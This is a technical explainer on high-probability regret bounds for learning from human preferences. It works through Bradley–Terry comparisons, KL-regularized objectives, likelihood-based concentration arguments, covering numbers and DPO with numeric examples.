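# High-Probability Regret Bounds for Learning from Human Preferences

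## What does a high-probability regret bound promise?

Developers commonly adapt language models to human wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such comparisons, an algorithm infers what people prefer and shifts the model towards it. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, and they see only a sample of the possible prompts and responses, so a sound algorithm can still produce a poor model through bad luck. A high-probability regret bound is a theorem that limits this risk. Regret is the value lost compared with the best policy, and the theorem gives an amount of regret that the algorithm exceeds with probability at most delta, a small number such as 0.05.

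The mathematics comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the outcome only of the option it picked. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes learning from human preferences as a contextual dueling bandit. In each round, a prompt arrives, the language model offers two responses, and an annotator gives a single noisy bit of feedback indicating which one is better.

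### One prompt, three responses

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and only three responses are possible. Response A is clear and correct, B is correct but muddled, and C is wrong. Suppose each response has a true reward between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly: 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. A policy, such as a language model, is a rule that gives each possible response a probability, given the prompt.

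Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between the responses' hidden rewards, 1/(1 + exp(−difference)). An annotator would then prefer A to B in 57% of comparisons and A to C in 69%. Even a perfect response would beat a worthless one (rewards 1 and 0) only 73% of the time, so a single label carries little information. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would leave these percentages unchanged, because only differences matter. The narrow range of rewards is a modelling choice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets rewards spread over an interval of any fixed width, which allows for near-certain preferences. For example, a difference of 10 gives the better response a 99.995% chance of winning.

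If the aim were reward alone, the best policy would always answer A. Practitioners usually aim at something else. They take the model as it stood before preference training, the reference policy, and penalize departures from it, partly because unrestrained training tends to damage abilities that the model already had. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under the new policy of the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities and those of the reference policy. This gives the KL-regularized objective,

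J(π) = (expected reward under π) − (1/eta) · KL(π, π_ref).

A small eta makes the penalty heavy and holds the policy close to the reference; a large eta lets it move. Many papers write beta for 1/eta. According to Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, nearly all RLHF practice for language models uses this objective, and its maximizer has a closed form, the Gibbs policy:

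π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(eta · R(x, a)) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, a is the response, R is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reference policy answers A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the formula gives the following.

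| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Gibbs policy, eta = 1 | Gibbs policy, eta = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear, correct) | 0.9 | 20% | 28.4% | 88.9% |
| B (muddled, correct) | 0.6 | 50% | 52.5% | 11.1% |
| C (wrong) | 0.1 | 30% | 19.1% | 0.04% |

When eta is 1, the optimal policy still gives the wrong answer almost one time in five. A regret bound for the KL-regularized objective limits how far a learned policy can fall short of that one, so even a policy with zero regret would give wrong answers just as often.

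### What counts as a loss

A policy's suboptimality is J of the best policy minus J of that policy. At eta = 1, the best policy is the Gibbs policy, with J = 0.55. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.51 and no penalty, so its suboptimality is 0.04. A policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 0.9 but a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, so its suboptimality is 1.26. At eta = 10, the same policy's penalty drops to 0.16 and its suboptimality to 0.01.

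Some papers drop the KL penalty when they evaluate a policy. Chen and colleagues fit their policy with the KL term but define suboptimality on the plain reward. By that measure, the policy that always answers A loses nothing, whereas the Gibbs policy with eta at 1 loses 0.31 on every prompt. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) keeps both the regularized and unregularized measures, because one may want to compete with the regularized optimum while caring only about the unregularized cost. Small regrets in two papers therefore need not mean equally good models, even when the theorems look alike.

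The same paper also points out that the KL term can give an infinite penalty to a policy that agrees almost perfectly with the optimum, if the policy gives some tiny probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. Analyses usually exclude this case by assuming bounded probability ratios. Gibbs policies satisfy this assumption automatically when rewards lie between 0 and 1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the policy's probability for any response is then between exp(−eta) and exp(eta) times the reference probability.

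Suboptimality suits a method that collects its data, trains once and delivers a final policy. An online method updates the policy after every round, and for it theorists add up the losses into the cumulative regret:

Regret(T) = the sum, over rounds t = 1 to T, of J(π_best) − J(π_t).

If cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round goes to zero. A bound on cumulative regret also limits the expected loss of a single policy picked at random from the sequence. With a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, such a policy is on average 0.01 below the optimum. Chen and colleagues use this kind of conversion to derive a number of comparisons sufficient for a given accuracy.

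Each round produces two responses, and papers differ on which ones count toward regret. Wu and colleagues draw one response from the current learned policy and the other from the reference policy, and count only the learned policy's response. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) do the same in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. In the example with eta at 10, the reference policy is 0.24 below the optimum, so counting its responses would add about 2,400 to the regret over 10,000 rounds, however well the algorithm learned. Both papers prove regret that grows roughly like a power of log T, which they could not do if they counted the reference policy's responses.

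The older dueling-bandit literature charges for what the annotator actually sees. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, give the two usual definitions. Average regret compares the best response with the mean reward of the pair, and weak regret compares it with the better member of the pair. For the pair A and C, average regret is 0.4 and weak regret is zero. Weak regret never exceeds average regret, which might suggest that it is easier to keep small. In the worst case it is not: *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (2022) proves that weak regret must grow at least in proportion to the square root of dT, where d is the number of features in a linear reward model, and average regret has a lower bound of the same order. (Neither result involves a KL penalty.)

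The right convention depends on who reads the responses. Liu and colleagues distinguish two situations. When a company learns from the users of a live product, both responses reach someone who wanted a good answer, so both should count toward regret. When it pays annotators, the quality of the responses they see hardly matters. The cost depends on the number of labels, and the goal is a final policy with small suboptimality. A theorem that counts only the learned policy's regret is a poor fit for a live product if the reference policy is much worse.

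### Expected value and realized reward

J averages over prompts and a policy's responses. A regret bound therefore limits how far the policies fall short of the optimal policy in J, but it doesn't limit how bad any single response can be. For example, with eta at 10, the optimal policy has zero regret but still answers C about once in 2,200 attempts.

The total reward over many rounds also fluctuates. If a system answers 10,000 times with the optimal policy for eta = 1, its regret is zero, but the total true reward of its answers has a standard deviation of about 27 around its expected value. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, make a similar distinction for ordinary bandits with numerical rewards. Their "pseudo-regret" uses the mean reward of each option the learner picked, and their "empirical regret" is the pseudo-regret minus the accumulated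 noise in the rewards received. The noise averages to zero, but in a single long run it can easily be larger than a regret that grows only logarithmically. Nearly all theorems for preference learning concern expected values, which is sensible because no algorithm can control the noise.

### The statement and its probability

With these definitions, a typical theorem states that for any delta between 0 and 1, Regret(T) ≤ B(T, N, delta) with probability at least 1 − delta. Here N is the size of the candidate class, the set of reward functions from which the algorithm chooses, and the theorem assumes that this set contains the true reward. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order eta · exp(2 · eta) · log T · log(NT/delta) for Bradley–Terry comparisons and an algorithm that simply plays the Gibbs policy of its current estimate.

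"Of order" hides a constant, which can be large. In their proof for numerical rewards, which states its constants, the bound is about 208,000 for eta = 1, 1,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and delta = 0.05. The same proof shows that regret per round is at most 1, so total regret could not have exceeded 10,000. The bound improves on this trivial limit of one per round only after about 360,000 rounds. Proofs of this kind are rarely optimized for small constants. They establish how regret grows with T, N and the other quantities, but do not forecast its size.

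The probability in the theorem covers the random draws made while the algorithm runs: the prompts, the responses sampled from the policies, and the annotators' labels. The true reward is fixed. If the algorithm were run many times with the same true reward, the regret would exceed B in at most a fraction delta of the runs. Since nobody knows the true reward, the theorem has to hold for every candidate reward. Delta is therefore not a degree of belief about what people want. It also does not account for wrong assumptions. If annotators share a bias that no candidate reward can express, or if their choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem no longer applies, and the probability of a large regret could be anything.

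Other guarantees in this literature use the same phrase but refer to different random draws. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − delta "over the evaluation prompts and rollouts", where a rollout is a response sampled from the policy. The bound limits the gap between a fixed policy's measured value and its true value. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and delta at 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.07 times a factor that depends on the KL penalty. Even when this gap is small, the policy may be much worse than the best policy, and a regret bound limits that difference.

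### Why not just bound the average?

Many theorems instead bound expected regret, which is the mean regret over all possible runs. Suppose method A always has a regret of 100, while method B has a regret of 50 in 99% of runs and 10,000 in the remaining 1%. Method B's expected regret is then 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 149.5.

Method A has lower mean regret, but method B has the smaller bound at delta = 0.05. B's regret is at most 50 with probability 0.99, which exceeds the required 0.95, so 50 is a valid bound for B, while the smallest valid bound for A is 100. At delta = 0.005, the bound must hold with probability 0.995. B's regret exceeds 50 too often to meet this requirement, so its smallest valid bound rises to 10,000, while A's remains 100.

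Neither kind of bound is simply the stronger one. The mean of 149.5 describes no run that ever happens. The bound of 50, for its part, would stay exactly the same if the bad runs cost a million instead of 10,000, although the mean would then rise to 10,049.5. A high-probability bound at a single delta puts no limit on the damage in the runs it leaves out, so one should ask for the bound at several values of delta, or as a function of it. (Converting one kind of bound into the other is possible, at a price.)

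Some real algorithms behave like Method B. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that well-known bandit algorithms, including upper confidence bound methods and Thompson sampling, achieve the best order of expected regret but have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of regret proportional to T can shrink as slowly as 1/T. An event with probability 1/T and regret T adds only a constant to the mean, so it has little effect on an analysis of expected regret. They compare designing for the mean alone to building an investment portfolio on expected return without considering other risks. Their setting has neither comparisons nor a KL penalty, so the result does not automatically apply to RLHF.

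In the example, the methods stay the same as delta changes. This is true of the greedy algorithm of Wang and colleagues, which does not take delta as an input, so its bounds for different deltas all describe the same algorithm. Zhao and colleagues add an uncertainty bonus to the estimated rewards, and the size of the bonus depends on delta, so a higher-confidence bound requires a slightly different algorithm.

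### How a typical proof goes

Most of the proofs take four steps, which *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) illustrates in the simple case of numerical rewards and K options. First, the proof shows that for one option in one round, the average observed reward is probably close to the true one. Second, it adds up the failure probabilities over all options and rounds, so that all the estimates are probably accurate at once. With a large candidate class, it adds them up over the candidates instead. Third, it converts error into regret. The KL penalty helps here because the loss in a round is at most eta times an average squared error. Fourth, it sums these losses over the rounds, and the bound follows because the errors shrink as observations accumulate.

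## How do noisy comparisons bound the error of every candidate at once?

To bound regret, a proof must first bound the error in the estimated preferences. The easiest case is a single pair of responses that annotators compare many times.

### One preference probability

Suppose 1,000 annotators independently compare responses A and B to "Why is the sky blue?", and each prefers A with probability 57.4%. The share who pick A will probably be close to 57.4%. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. It is a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of random observations lies far from its expected value. For m independent labels and any distance ε,

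P(|observed share − true probability| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2 · m · ε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an error of at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.043 with probability at least 95%. The observed share then lies between 53.1% and 61.7%, so most labels favor the better response.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative random quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches 1/delta with probability at most delta. Hoeffding's argument applies this to an exponential of the accumulated error. The exponential turns a sum over labels into a product, whose mean is easy to bound one factor at a time. Taking logarithms at the end leaves delta inside a logarithm, so requiring higher confidence loosens the bound only modestly. Proofs about preference learning apply the same method to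 a different quantity.

### A candidate chosen after seeing the labels

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate that does not depend on the labels, but an RLHF algorithm picks the reward function that fits the labels best.

Suppose we have 100 comparisons between equally good responses, so that every label is a fair coin flip, and a class of a million candidates that each guess the 100 winners at random. Each candidate should match about 50 labels, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it matches 74 or more is below 1 in 100,000. But the probability that the best of the million matches 74 or more is 57%. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the best record would therefore typically select one with about 74% accuracy on these labels, even though they are pure noise.

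The usual fix is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the error bound for each of N candidates fails with probability at most delta/N, then the probability that any of them fails is at most delta. So with probability at least 1 - delta, the bounds hold for all candidates, including whichever one the algorithm picks later. In the formulas, ln(1/delta) becomes ln(N/delta).

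With delta = 0.05, going from one candidate to a million raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 16.8. With 100 labels, the one-sided Hoeffding bound on how far a candidate's record can exceed its true accuracy is 12 percentage points for a single candidate and 29 points for all million at once. A candidate with 50% true accuracy, the same as a coin flip, could have a 74% record and still be within the 29-point bound. Reducing that bound to 12 points would take 5.6 times as many labels.

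The union bound holds however the candidates are related. It is loose when many of them are nearly identical, because they tend to fail in the same runs and the sum counts each of those runs once for every candidate that fails.

### The likelihood argument

Hoeffding's inequality is also limited here because a real dataset rarely contains the same pair of responses twice, so there is no observed share to compare with a prediction. Proofs therefore use the likelihood, the probability that a candidate assigns to all the observed labels together.

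A query z consists of a prompt and two responses. A candidate P is a function that assigns a probability P(z) to annotators preferring the first response, and P_true is the function that gives the actual probability. The maximum likelihood estimate is the candidate under which the observed labels are most probable.

For a single label, divide the probability that a candidate gives to it by the probability that P_true gives to it. The mean of this ratio is exactly 1 for any candidate, however bad, provided P_true rules out neither label: weighting each ratio by P_true cancels the denominator and leaves the candidate's own probabilities, which add up to 1. The mean of the ratio therefore cannot separate good candidates from bad ones, but the mean of its square root can. With p for P_true(z) and q for P(z),

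mean of the square root = √(p · q) + √((1 − p) · (1 − q)) = 1 − h² ≤ exp(−h²).

The quantity h is the Hellinger distance between the two predictions, scaled so that it is 0 when they agree and never exceeds 1. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses the same convention. For the pair A and C, where the true probability is 69%, a candidate that assigns 50% has h² = 0.019. After a thousand independent comparisons of that pair, the mean of the square root of the candidate's likelihood ratio would be about 5 in a billion.

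Each candidate has a running product W that starts at 1. Each round multiplies W by the square root of the likelihood ratio for the new label and by exp(h²) for the new query. Given everything that has happened so far, the combined factor has mean at most 1, so W is a nonnegative supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

The next step uses Ville's inequality, as stated in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* (2025). If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever exceeds 1/delta is at most delta. For example, with delta = 0.05, a gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot borrow and only plays fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 dollars would hold more than one dollar on average, which is impossible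 when no game is favourable.

Taking logarithms, and giving each of the N candidates a failure probability of delta/N, yields the following inequality. With probability at least 1 − delta, for every candidate P and every number of rounds n,

sum of h² over the first n queries ≤ ln(N/delta) + ½ · (log-likelihood of P_true − log-likelihood of P).

The proof now needs realizability, the assumption that P_true belongs to the class. The maximum likelihood estimate then fits the labels at least as well as P_true does, so the last term is zero or negative for that candidate. Since (p − q)² is never more than 2h², the squared errors of the estimate P_est satisfy

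sum over i = 1 to n of (P_est(z_i) − P_true(z_i))² ≤ 2 · ln(N/delta).

The right-hand side does not grow with n. With ten times as many comparisons, the bound on the total squared error stays the same, so the bound on the average squared error falls by a factor of ten.

The argument does not require independent queries, so an algorithm may choose each query based on all earlier labels, as long as the new label follows P_true for that query. The argument also does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so it covers preferences that do not come from a single reward. If several candidates tie for the highest likelihood, the bound covers all of them.

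The inequality (p − q)² ≤ 2h² is nearly an equality when both probabilities are near one half, but it is loose for lopsided preferences. If the true probability is 99% and a candidate assigns 89%, 2h² is more than five times the squared error. Each such comparison therefore counts much more heavily against the wrong candidate than the final bound reflects.

### A million candidates and 10,000 comparisons

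With N = 1,000,000 and delta = 0.05, the total squared error is at most 2 × 16.81 = 33.6. Over 10,000 comparisons, the mean squared error is at most 0.00336, so the root-mean-square error of the estimated preference probabilities is at most about 5.8 percentage points on the queries that annotators answered. The table shows the same bound for other cases, all with delta = 0.05.

| Comparisons | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates | 10¹² candidates |
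|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 0.183 | 0.247 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

Going from a million candidates to a trillion raises the bound by about a third. The bound depends on delta through the same logarithm, so it also grows slowly as delta gets smaller.

An error of 5.8 points is small next to the 19 points by which A's chance of beating C exceeds one half, but not next to the 7.4 points for A against B. It is also only an average. If one pair of responses accounts for 100 of the 10,000 comparisons and the estimate is perfect on the rest, the bound still allows an error of 58 points on that pair. A policy that often gives responses the dataset rarely compares could therefore do badly even though the bound holds.

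The estimate must also maximize the likelihood, or come close. By the inequality above, if the fitted candidate's total log-likelihood is lower than that of P_true, the difference adds directly to the 33.6. An average shortfall of 0.01 per comparison adds 100 over 10,000 comparisons, which doubles the bound on the root-mean-square error to 0.116. Such a shortfall is easy to dismiss because practitioners usually watch the loss per comparison rather than the total.

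### Why published constants differ

Papers state this result with several different constants, partly because their notation differs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) defines the squared Hellinger distance without the factor of one half, so its value is twice h², and its bound of 2 · ln(N/delta)/n agrees with the one above. *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* gives 3 · ln(M/delta)/(2n) for M models.

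A more important difference is that *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) bounds the sum of squared errors by ln(N/delta), without the factor of 2. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) follows the same proof for its Lemma H.6, which has ln(1/delta) for a single candidate where the square-root argument gives 2 · ln(1/delta). The proof treats the mean of the likelihood ratio as smaller than 1 for a wrong candidate, but that mean is exactly 1, and only the mean of the ratio's square root is smaller.

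An example with two candidates shows that the 2 cannot simply be removed from the bound. Suppose the responses are equally good, so that P_true gives the first response a 50% chance of winning on every query, while the other candidate gives it 52.76%. Over 10,000 comparisons, the other candidate's squared errors add up to 7.62, slightly more than ln(2/0.001) = 7.60. If the bound held without the 2 at delta = 0.001, maximum likelihood would pick that candidate in at most 0.1% of runs. But it picks that candidate whenever the first response wins at least 5,139 times, which happens in about 0.28% of runs.

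The correction doesn't change the stated form of theorems that hide constants, such as the regret bounds of Lee and colleagues. It does matter for anyone running the offline algorithm of Ye and colleagues as written. That algorithm keeps every candidate whose squared differences from the estimate sum to at most ln(N/delta) over the observed queries. To guarantee keeping P_true with the stated probability, the threshold should be 2 · ln(N/delta), which is 33.6 instead of 16.8 in the running example.

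### From observed queries to new ones

The bound so far applies only to the queries in the dataset. The deployed policy will receive new prompts, so most proofs must also bound the expected squared error under the sampling distribution, from which the prompts and response pairs were drawn.

Ye and colleagues get there with a second concentration inequality. A squared error lies between 0 and 1, and an average of such quantities is unlikely to fall far below its expected value. If X is the squared difference on a random query, the mean of exp(−X) is at most exp(−0.63 · mean of X). The supermartingale argument then works as before. With a union bound over the class, it shows that

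½ · n · (expected squared difference) ≤ (observed sum of squared differences) + ln(N/delta).

The inequality would also hold with 0.63 in place of one half. Substituting 2 · ln(N/delta) for the observed sum bounds the expected squared error by 6 · ln(N/delta)/n. Two inequalities now have to hold, so each is allowed to fail with probability delta/2. In the running example, the root-mean-square error is then at most 0.102 on a new query, compared with 0.058 on the observed ones.

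The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is cruder and would be too loose here. It bounds the gap between a sum of T bounded terms and the sum of their conditional means by R · √(8T · ln(2/delta)), where R is the largest possible size of a term. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) lists it among its tools. With R = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 543, which is 16 times the total squared error it would be correcting. The inequality above adds only a logarithm because a nonnegative quantity with a tiny mean also has a tiny variance.

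Likelihood-based estimates don't need the second step. The derivation averaged the square root over the label alone, with the query held fixed. Averaging over the random query as well gives 1 minus the *expected* h², and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses this form, which bounds the expected error directly for independent samples. The figure for new queries is again 0.058. The two-step route is still useful when the algorithm itself uses sums over observed queries, as Ye and colleagues' algorithm does to decide which candidates to keep.

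Both routes give a guarantee for new queries drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. That guarantee may not hold once training shifts the policy towards other responses.

### Infinitely many candidates

A reward model with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, for which ln(N/delta) is infinite. But candidates with almost identical parameters make almost identical predictions, so the bound does not need to count each of them separately. Proofs replace the class with a finite set such that every candidate lies within a small distance ε of some member. The smallest size of such a set is the covering number.

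Take a linear reward with ten parameters, in which the parameter vector and the feature vector of each response have length at most 1. A standard volume argument gives a covering set of at most (1 + 2/ε)¹⁰ members. For ε = 0.0001, this is about 10⁴³, and its logarithm is 99. The proof runs as follows:

1. Apply the likelihood inequality to every member of the covering set. This costs 2 × (99 + 3) = 204.
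2. Find the member nearest to the maximum likelihood estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its log-likelihood for each label differs from the estimate's by at most 2ε, so over 10,000 labels it falls short by at most 2. This makes the total 206.
3. Return to the estimate itself. Its preference probabilities differ from those of the nearby member by at most ε/2, which is negligible.

The root-mean-square error is then at most 0.144 for 10,000 comparisons. Making ε ten times smaller would add only 46 to the total. In general, for a class with d parameters, the logarithm of the covering number grows like d · ln(1/ε), so roughly d · ln(n) replaces the ln(N) in the bound for a finite class.

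The parameter count can overstate the size of a structured class. Lee and colleagues describe preferences between responses with d features by a d × d matrix of rank at most 2r. For matrices of size at most S, the covering number is at most (9S/ε)^(2(2d + 1)r). With d = 100 and r = 1, the exponent is 402, whereas a matrix of this kind with no limit on rank would have 4,950 free entries. Their final bound on the squared errors is therefore of order ln(T/delta) + d · r · ln(LST), where L limits how fast the log-likelihood changes with the matrix.

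That rate of change must be limited because, when a model can assign probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, a tiny change in its parameters can change the log-likelihood greatly. *PASTA* (2025), a paper on choosing which products to offer customers, identifies unbounded likelihood ratios as the main difficulty for general classes. Its proof keeps the ratios bounded by mixing a little of the true distribution into every candidate, a step used only in the proof because nobody could compute the mixture. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't have this problem, because the log-likelihood of a label never changes by more than the reward difference does.

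Another option is to use brackets. A bracket consists of a lower function, an upper function, and all the candidates that lie between them everywhere. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets, each of at most a given width, needed to contain the whole class. Brackets suit likelihood arguments because the upper function gives each label at least as much probability as any candidate in the bracket, so the proof needs no limit on the rate of change. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) uses the bracketing number in its regret bound and notes that, for a linear class with d parameters, its logarithm is about d, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also notes that the bracketing number at width 2ε is never smaller than the covering number at distance ε.

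The cover is used only in the analysis, so it doesn't make the algorithm harder to run. As *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (2021) emphasizes, the estimator never has to construct it.

### Linear rewards without a cover

For linear rewards there is a more direct method, which builds on another way to derive the union bound. Each of the N candidates has its own supermartingale W, and the average of all N is also a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, this average stays below 1/delta at all times with probability at least 1 − delta. Because the terms are nonnegative, each W is at most N times the average and so stays below N/delta, as in the union bound. The same argument works for a weighted average, where ln W stays below ln(1/(w · delta)) for a candidate with weight w. One can therefore give more weight to candidates that seem plausible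 in advance and still cover an infinite list.

With a linear reward, one can average over a continuous spread of directions in parameter space. For a Gaussian spread, the integral has an exact formula, and the result is the *self-normalized* bound. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, use such a bound for a system that sends each request to one of several language models and learns whether the user was satisfied. Their feedback concerns single responses, but the algebra carries over to comparisons if x stands for the difference between two responses' feature vectors. With probability at least 1 − delta, in all rounds t and for every x,

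|error in the reward of x| ≤ (1/kappa) · [½ · √(d · ln(1 + tL²/(d · b)) + 2 · ln(2/delta)) + S · √b] · ‖x‖_V.

L and S are the maximum lengths of the feature and parameter vectors, and b is the strength of a small penalty that stabilizes the fit. The factor ½ arises because labels lie between 0 and 1, as in Hoeffding's inequality. Kappa is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range, and dividing by it converts errors in probability into errors in reward. The last factor, ‖x‖_V, measures how little past queries reveal about the direction x. It is 1/√b when no query has a component along x, and it shrinks like one over the square root of the number of queries along x.

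For d = 10, 10,000 rounds, delta = 0.05, and L, S and b all equal to 1, the bracket is about 5.4 and kappa is 0.197. After 1,000 unit-length queries along one direction, the reward error in that direction is at most 0.86. In an unexplored direction the bound is 27, which is too large to be informative because these rewards lie between −1 and 1. Even 0.86 is a weak guarantee on that scale. The advantage over the likelihood bound is that this bound applies to each individual pair of responses, including new ones, and an algorithm can compute it during training to choose its next query.

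### How a proof divides delta

A complete proof usually needs several random events to occur together: the likelihood bound holds, the expected error stays close to the observed error, and perhaps the sampled prompts are representative. The good event is that all of them occur. If there are three and each fails with probability at most delta/3, the union bound gives the good event a probability of at least 1 − delta. Replacing delta with delta/3 adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the logarithm and raises the bound from 0.058 to 0.060.

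A bound that has to hold in every round is looser if the proof treats the rounds separately. Lee and colleagues first prove their bound for one fixed round, then give each of the T rounds a failure probability of delta/T. This replaces delta with delta/T in the logarithm and is the source of the T in many published bounds, including the log(NT/delta) in the regret bound of Wu and colleagues for a class of N preference functions. For 10,000 rounds, it adds 9.2 to the logarithm, which raises the root-mean-square bound in the running example from 0.058 to 0.072.

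Ville's inequality avoids this penalty for a finite class because it covers all rounds at once. With such a *time-uniform* bound, an annotation project can stop whenever the results look good enough, and the guarantee still holds. A bound for a fixed n doesn't cover this case, because the project decides when to stop after seeing the data. Xie and colleagues list a general time-uniform inequality, valid for all rounds up to T. Substituting half the logarithm of the ratio of P_true's probability to the candidate's gives the likelihood bound in one line.

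The shares do not have to be equal. Anjarlekar and colleagues let their confidence bound fail with probability T raised to a power below −2.5, which is less than 1 in 10 billion for 10,000 rounds. The term 2 · ln(2/delta) inside the square root of the self-normalized bound then grows from 7.4 to at least 47. Because the dimension term is already 69, even this extreme choice raises the bracket by only about a fifth.

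### Policies as rewards

So far, the candidates have been reward or preference functions. Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The same bound applies to DPO because every policy corresponds to a reward.

The correspondence comes from solving the Gibbs formula for the reward instead of the policy:

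R(x, a) = (1/eta) · ln(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + (1/eta) · ln Z(x).

The last term is unknown, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Any policy therefore determines the probability that one response beats another, which is the logistic function of 1/eta times the difference between their log-ratios. DPO chooses the policy that makes the observed comparisons most probable, which is maximum likelihood over a class of policies.

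In the sky example with eta = 1, the Gibbs policy gives A a probability of 28.4%, compared with 20% under the reference policy, so the log-ratio is 0.35. For B, the probabilities are 52.5% and 50%, so the log-ratio is 0.05. The difference between the two log-ratios is 0.30, which equals the difference between the true rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. The reference policy's own log-ratios are all zero, and it corresponds to an annotator with no preferences.

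Each of the N policies thus supplies one preference function, so the union bound runs over policies instead of rewards. Realizability now means that the class contains the optimal Gibbs policy. If it does, 10,000 comparisons give the same bound of 0.058 for a million policies as for a million reward functions. Xie and colleagues add an exploration bonus to DPO and run it online, and their guarantee contains ln(N · T/delta), where N is the number of policies.

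They also show how to build a policy class from a class of value functions by turning each function into its Gibbs policy. The policy class is no larger than the original class, and it contains the optimal policy whenever the original contains the optimal value function. It can be smaller, because two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt give the same policy.

The correspondence breaks down when a policy gives zero probability to a response that the annotators saw. The log-ratio is then minus infinity, and a single label in favour of that response rules the policy out. Very small probabilities lead to implicit rewards of very large magnitude, so Xie and colleagues assume a limit on the log-ratios, which appears as a factor in their final bound.

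## How much is lost in going from preferences to rewards?

The bounds so far limit errors in preference probabilities, but regret measures lost reward. As in the bound for linear rewards, a proof can convert probability errors into reward errors by dividing by kappa, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range. This adds only a small factor when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. When rewards spread more widely, it can increase the bound more than everything else in it.

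### Dividing by the slope

Let z be the true difference between two responses' rewards, z_est the estimated difference, and σ the logistic function. By the mean value theorem, some point c between z and z_est satisfies

σ(z_est) − σ(z) = σ′(c) · (z_est − z).

The left-hand side is the error in the preference probability. Since the slope at c is at least kappa,

|error in the reward difference| ≤ |error in the preference probability| / kappa.

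The slope at z is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), so the inverse slope is exp(z) + 2 + exp(−z), which grows exponentially with the reward difference.

| Reward difference z | Chance that the better response wins | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

In the running example, a million candidates and 10,000 comparisons gave a root-mean-square error of at most 5.8 percentage points. With rewards between 0 and 1, multiplying by 5.1 gives an error of at most 0.30 in the reward difference, which is as large as the gap between responses A and B. If rewards span a range of 10, the same calculation gives a bound of 1,280, which is useless because no difference can exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 0.30 would take about 19 million times as many comparisons, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number.

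This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats every label as being as noisy as a coin flip, but lopsided comparisons nearly always come out the same way. If annotators compare a single pair n times, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about √(inverse slope / n) for large n, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the inverse slope rather than its square. A pair with a difference of 10 still needs about 5,500 times as many labels as an evenly matched pair.

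### Why a very poor response is a bad yardstick

Suppose the rewards for "Why is the sky blue?" are now 10 for a clear answer A, 8 for a muddled answer B and 0 for a string of random characters. A beats the random characters in 99.995% of comparisons and B beats them in 99.966%. If annotators compare each answer with the random characters 1,000 times, there is a 68% chance that both answers win every time, in which case the 2,000 labels give no information about which answer is better. A beats B in 88% of direct comparisons, so the majority of eleven such labels favours A with a probability above 99.9%.

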